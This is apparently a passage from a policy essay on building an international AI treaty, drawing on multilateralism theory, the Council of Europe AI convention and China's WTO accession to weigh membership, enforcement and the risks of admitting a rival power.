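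The advocates disagree about China largely because they fear different things. Amodei worries about AI accidents too, but he also fears what a repressive government would do with AI that works, so he starts by choosing who may have it. Scher and colleagues mainly fear that nobody could control superintelligence. Giving democracies a monopoly on AI would not reduce that danger, and China's restraint would matter as much as America's.

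### Wide membership or strict rules

Political scientists have long argued that a treaty with more members must have weaker rules, because the least willing state limits what the others can agree to. *Managing the Evolution of Multilateralism* (Downs, Rocke and Barsoom, 1998) models a way around this. In the model, states that want strict rules begin alone and then admit others, starting with the most willing. Each newcomer accepts existing rules that it cannot easily weaken, so the group ends up with stricter rules than if every state had joined at the start.

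Michael Gilligan replied in *Is There a Broader-Deeper Trade-off in International Multilateral Agreements?* (2004) that the trade-off comes from assuming that every member must do the same thing. If members can take on different duties, admitting a reluctant state doesn't require the others to do less.

Suppose three states can restrain their AI programmes on an invented scale from 0 to 10. State A would accept restraint of up to 9, B up to 7 and C up to 3.

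| Arrangement | A | B | C | Total restraint | Weakest restraint |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One rule for all three | 3 | 3 | 3 | 9 | 3 |
| Strict core of A and B | 7 | 7 | 0 | 14 | 0 |
| Strict core, C joins later | 7 | 7 | 7 | 21 | 7 |
| Different duties from the start | 9 | 7 | 3 | 19 | 3 |

If each state's effort adds to the total, as with pollution, the strict core does better than a weak rule covering all three states, even if C never joins. If one unrestrained project could cause a catastrophe, the weakest restraint matters most, and the strict core is the worst arrangement in the table. If safety requires at least 5 from every state, only the third arrangement succeeds, and only if C becomes willing to accept 7 before it builds something dangerous. The advice to start with a strict core therefore depends on having time to bring C in.

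Giving members different duties could also be harder to accept for AI than it was for ozone, because a state allowed to train larger models might gain power over its neighbours, whereas a developing country that used CFCs for ten more years did not. The members could keep one limit on training for everyone and vary terms that do not affect military strength, such as financial contributions, deadlines for registering chips and the nationality of inspectors. In the example, concessions of this kind might persuade C to move from 3 to 5.

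### The Council of Europe's AI convention

The negotiators of the Council of Europe's AI convention chose wide membership over strict rules. *Global AI Regulation at a Time of Transformation* (Hoxtell, 2025), which reconstructs the talks partly from interviews, reports that many EU governments thought attracting more countries mattered more than an ambitious text. They gave up little, because the EU's own AI Act would regulate companies in their countries anyway.

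The hardest argument was over private companies. The European Commission wanted the treaty to cover them unless a state opted out. The United States, backed by Canada, Japan and the United Kingdom, would accept binding rules only for public bodies and the companies working for them. The final text lets each state choose how to deal with other companies, as long as it declares its choice when it ratifies. Javadi thinks the Americans might have walked out otherwise. Companies could see that they had little to fear, and according to Hoxtell, far fewer of their representatives came to the plenary meetings after the July 2023 draft appeared.

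The wish for more members explains the treaty's weak duties on companies better than it explains the exemption for national security. American officials wanted the treaty to cover security uses of AI, partly so that governments such as China's could not join without accepting those rules. EU governments had insisted on keeping security out of the AI Act, and they gave the Commission no mandate to include it in the treaty. A purely European treaty would therefore probably have contained the exemption too.

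By October 2026, twenty states and the European Union had signed the Council of Europe's AI convention, according to the Dutch Treaty Database's *Council of Europe Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence*. Only the EU had ratified it. CADE's *European Union ratifies Council of Europe AI convention* reports that it did so on 15 May, during a ministers' meeting in Chișinău. The convention needs five ratifications to enter into force, including three from Council of Europe members. The EU is not a member, so the convention still needs at least four more ratifications, three of them from members.

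China, India and Russia did not take part in the negotiations. The United States signed in September 2024, but Hoxtell thinks it is highly unlikely to ratify while Trump is president. As with the revised seabed rules, other states accepted weaker terms to satisfy Washington, and the United States may never ratify.

The convention does show how a treaty can let its signatories take on different duties. The EU and Norway have declared that they will apply its principles to private companies, while Ukraine has promised "other appropriate measures". The American preference did not stop the Europeans from doing more. But governments also resisted detailed obligations on research and development, where an AI stewardship treaty would need its strictest rules.

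### China's entry to the World Trade Organization

The members of the World Trade Organization (WTO) made China accept detailed conditions before they let it in. China applied in 1986 to resume its place in the organisation's predecessor, the General Agreement on Tariffs and Trade. It joined the WTO on 11 December 2001, after reaching separate agreements with the United States, the European Union and many other members.

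Some of the terms were harsher than those the existing members had accepted. For twelve years, other members could use special rules to limit sudden increases in imports from China. China agreed to yearly reviews of its compliance for eight years, followed by a final one. It also promised not to make foreign companies hand over technology in return for permission to invest.

China's record was best on promises that outsiders could measure. Its government says it cut the average tariff from 15.3% in 2001 to 9.8% by 2010, as it had agreed. In 2014 China lost a case that the United States, the European Union and Japan had brought against its limits on rare-earth exports, and it dropped its export quotas the following year. In 2018 James Bacchus, Simon Lester and Huan Zhu reviewed such disputes for the Cato Institute, a free-market think tank, and found that China had moved towards greater market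 access in nearly every completed case.

China's promises about its government's dealings with companies were much harder to enforce. American firms complained that Chinese officials pressed them for technology in private, which left no written rule to challenge. In January 2018 the US Trade Representative told Congress that the United States had "erred" in supporting China's entry into the WTO on those terms. China replied that it had kept its commitments.

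The special terms also caused disputes. In 2016 China brought a case against the European Union over a rule that made it easier to impose duties on cheap Chinese goods, arguing that the rule had expired.

An AI treaty's members could expect similar differences in compliance. They could count the chips in a registered data centre much more easily than they could detect a laboratory's secret work on forbidden methods. They would also have the most bargaining power just before a new member joined. The WTO has no procedure for expelling a member, and expulsion from an AI treaty might be useless, since it would end inspections of a dangerous programme. Members would therefore have reason to deliver the promised chips and money in instalments.

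### What could go wrong after inviting a rival

A fifteen-year wait like China's would be too long for an AI treaty. Talks can take longer with more participants, but a single powerful participant can also delay them. In the Council of Europe talks, the European Commission deliberately slowed progress until it received a mandate in November 2022, and serious negotiation began the next spring.

The founders could apply provisional limits to themselves at once, reserve a seat for the outsider until a fixed date, and leave a few articles open for it to negotiate. The outsider could then free-ride on those limits while it kept training models, and it would have good reason to ask for extensions. The founders might find it easier to grant one than to go ahead without the power they most needed.

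Once inside, a hostile member could use a veto to keep the limits from tightening as training methods improved. The treaty could instead have the limits tighten on a published schedule unless a large majority voted to stop them. The WTO has used a similar rule since 1995, adopting its judges' rulings unless every member objects, including the winner. But appointments to the WTO's appeal court still required consensus, and the United States blocked them, leaving the court unable to hear cases after December 2019. A member could do the same under an AI treaty if appointing inspectors or a technical director required every member's approval. A great power could also leave the treaty if it lost too many votes.

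A rival might join mainly to get chips, models and knowledge, then withdraw. The members could reduce this risk by keeping the most powerful chips in monitored data centres and offering models as an online service instead of handing over copies. A government could still use the models' answers to train its own system, a technique called distillation. Anthropic names distillation as one reason Chinese AI has stayed close behind American AI. A halt to developing better models would leave less to copy, but inspectors could still learn how the other side's best systems worked.

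Remote access also makes the offer less attractive, because the host government could cut it off at short notice. An outside power would therefore want its own stock of chips, which would make it easier for that power to break out of the treaty.

If the founders offer generous terms, other governments may learn to threaten a rival bloc. In the earlier payoff model, a sceptical outsider that could lead a bloc would join for about 19% of the prize, while one that was bluffing and could only stay out alone would accept 9%. If the founders fear catastrophe as much as the worried government in that model did, a 9% deal that the outsider accepts is worth about 81 points to them, a 19% deal about 72, and a race against a bloc 36. They should then offer the higher share if they think the chance that the threat is real is more than about 21%. Offering it to a government that is probably bluffing can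 therefore be sensible, although the calculation ignores what the next government learns from the offer.

States would gain less by bluffing if the members published their terms. The members could tie benefits to the chips a state put under inspection and the training it gave up, at the same rate for everyone. This would still reward states for having built large programmes, so the founders would need to count only chips owned before a past date. Any power that rose later would then have a new grievance, as India did over the NPT's cut-off date.
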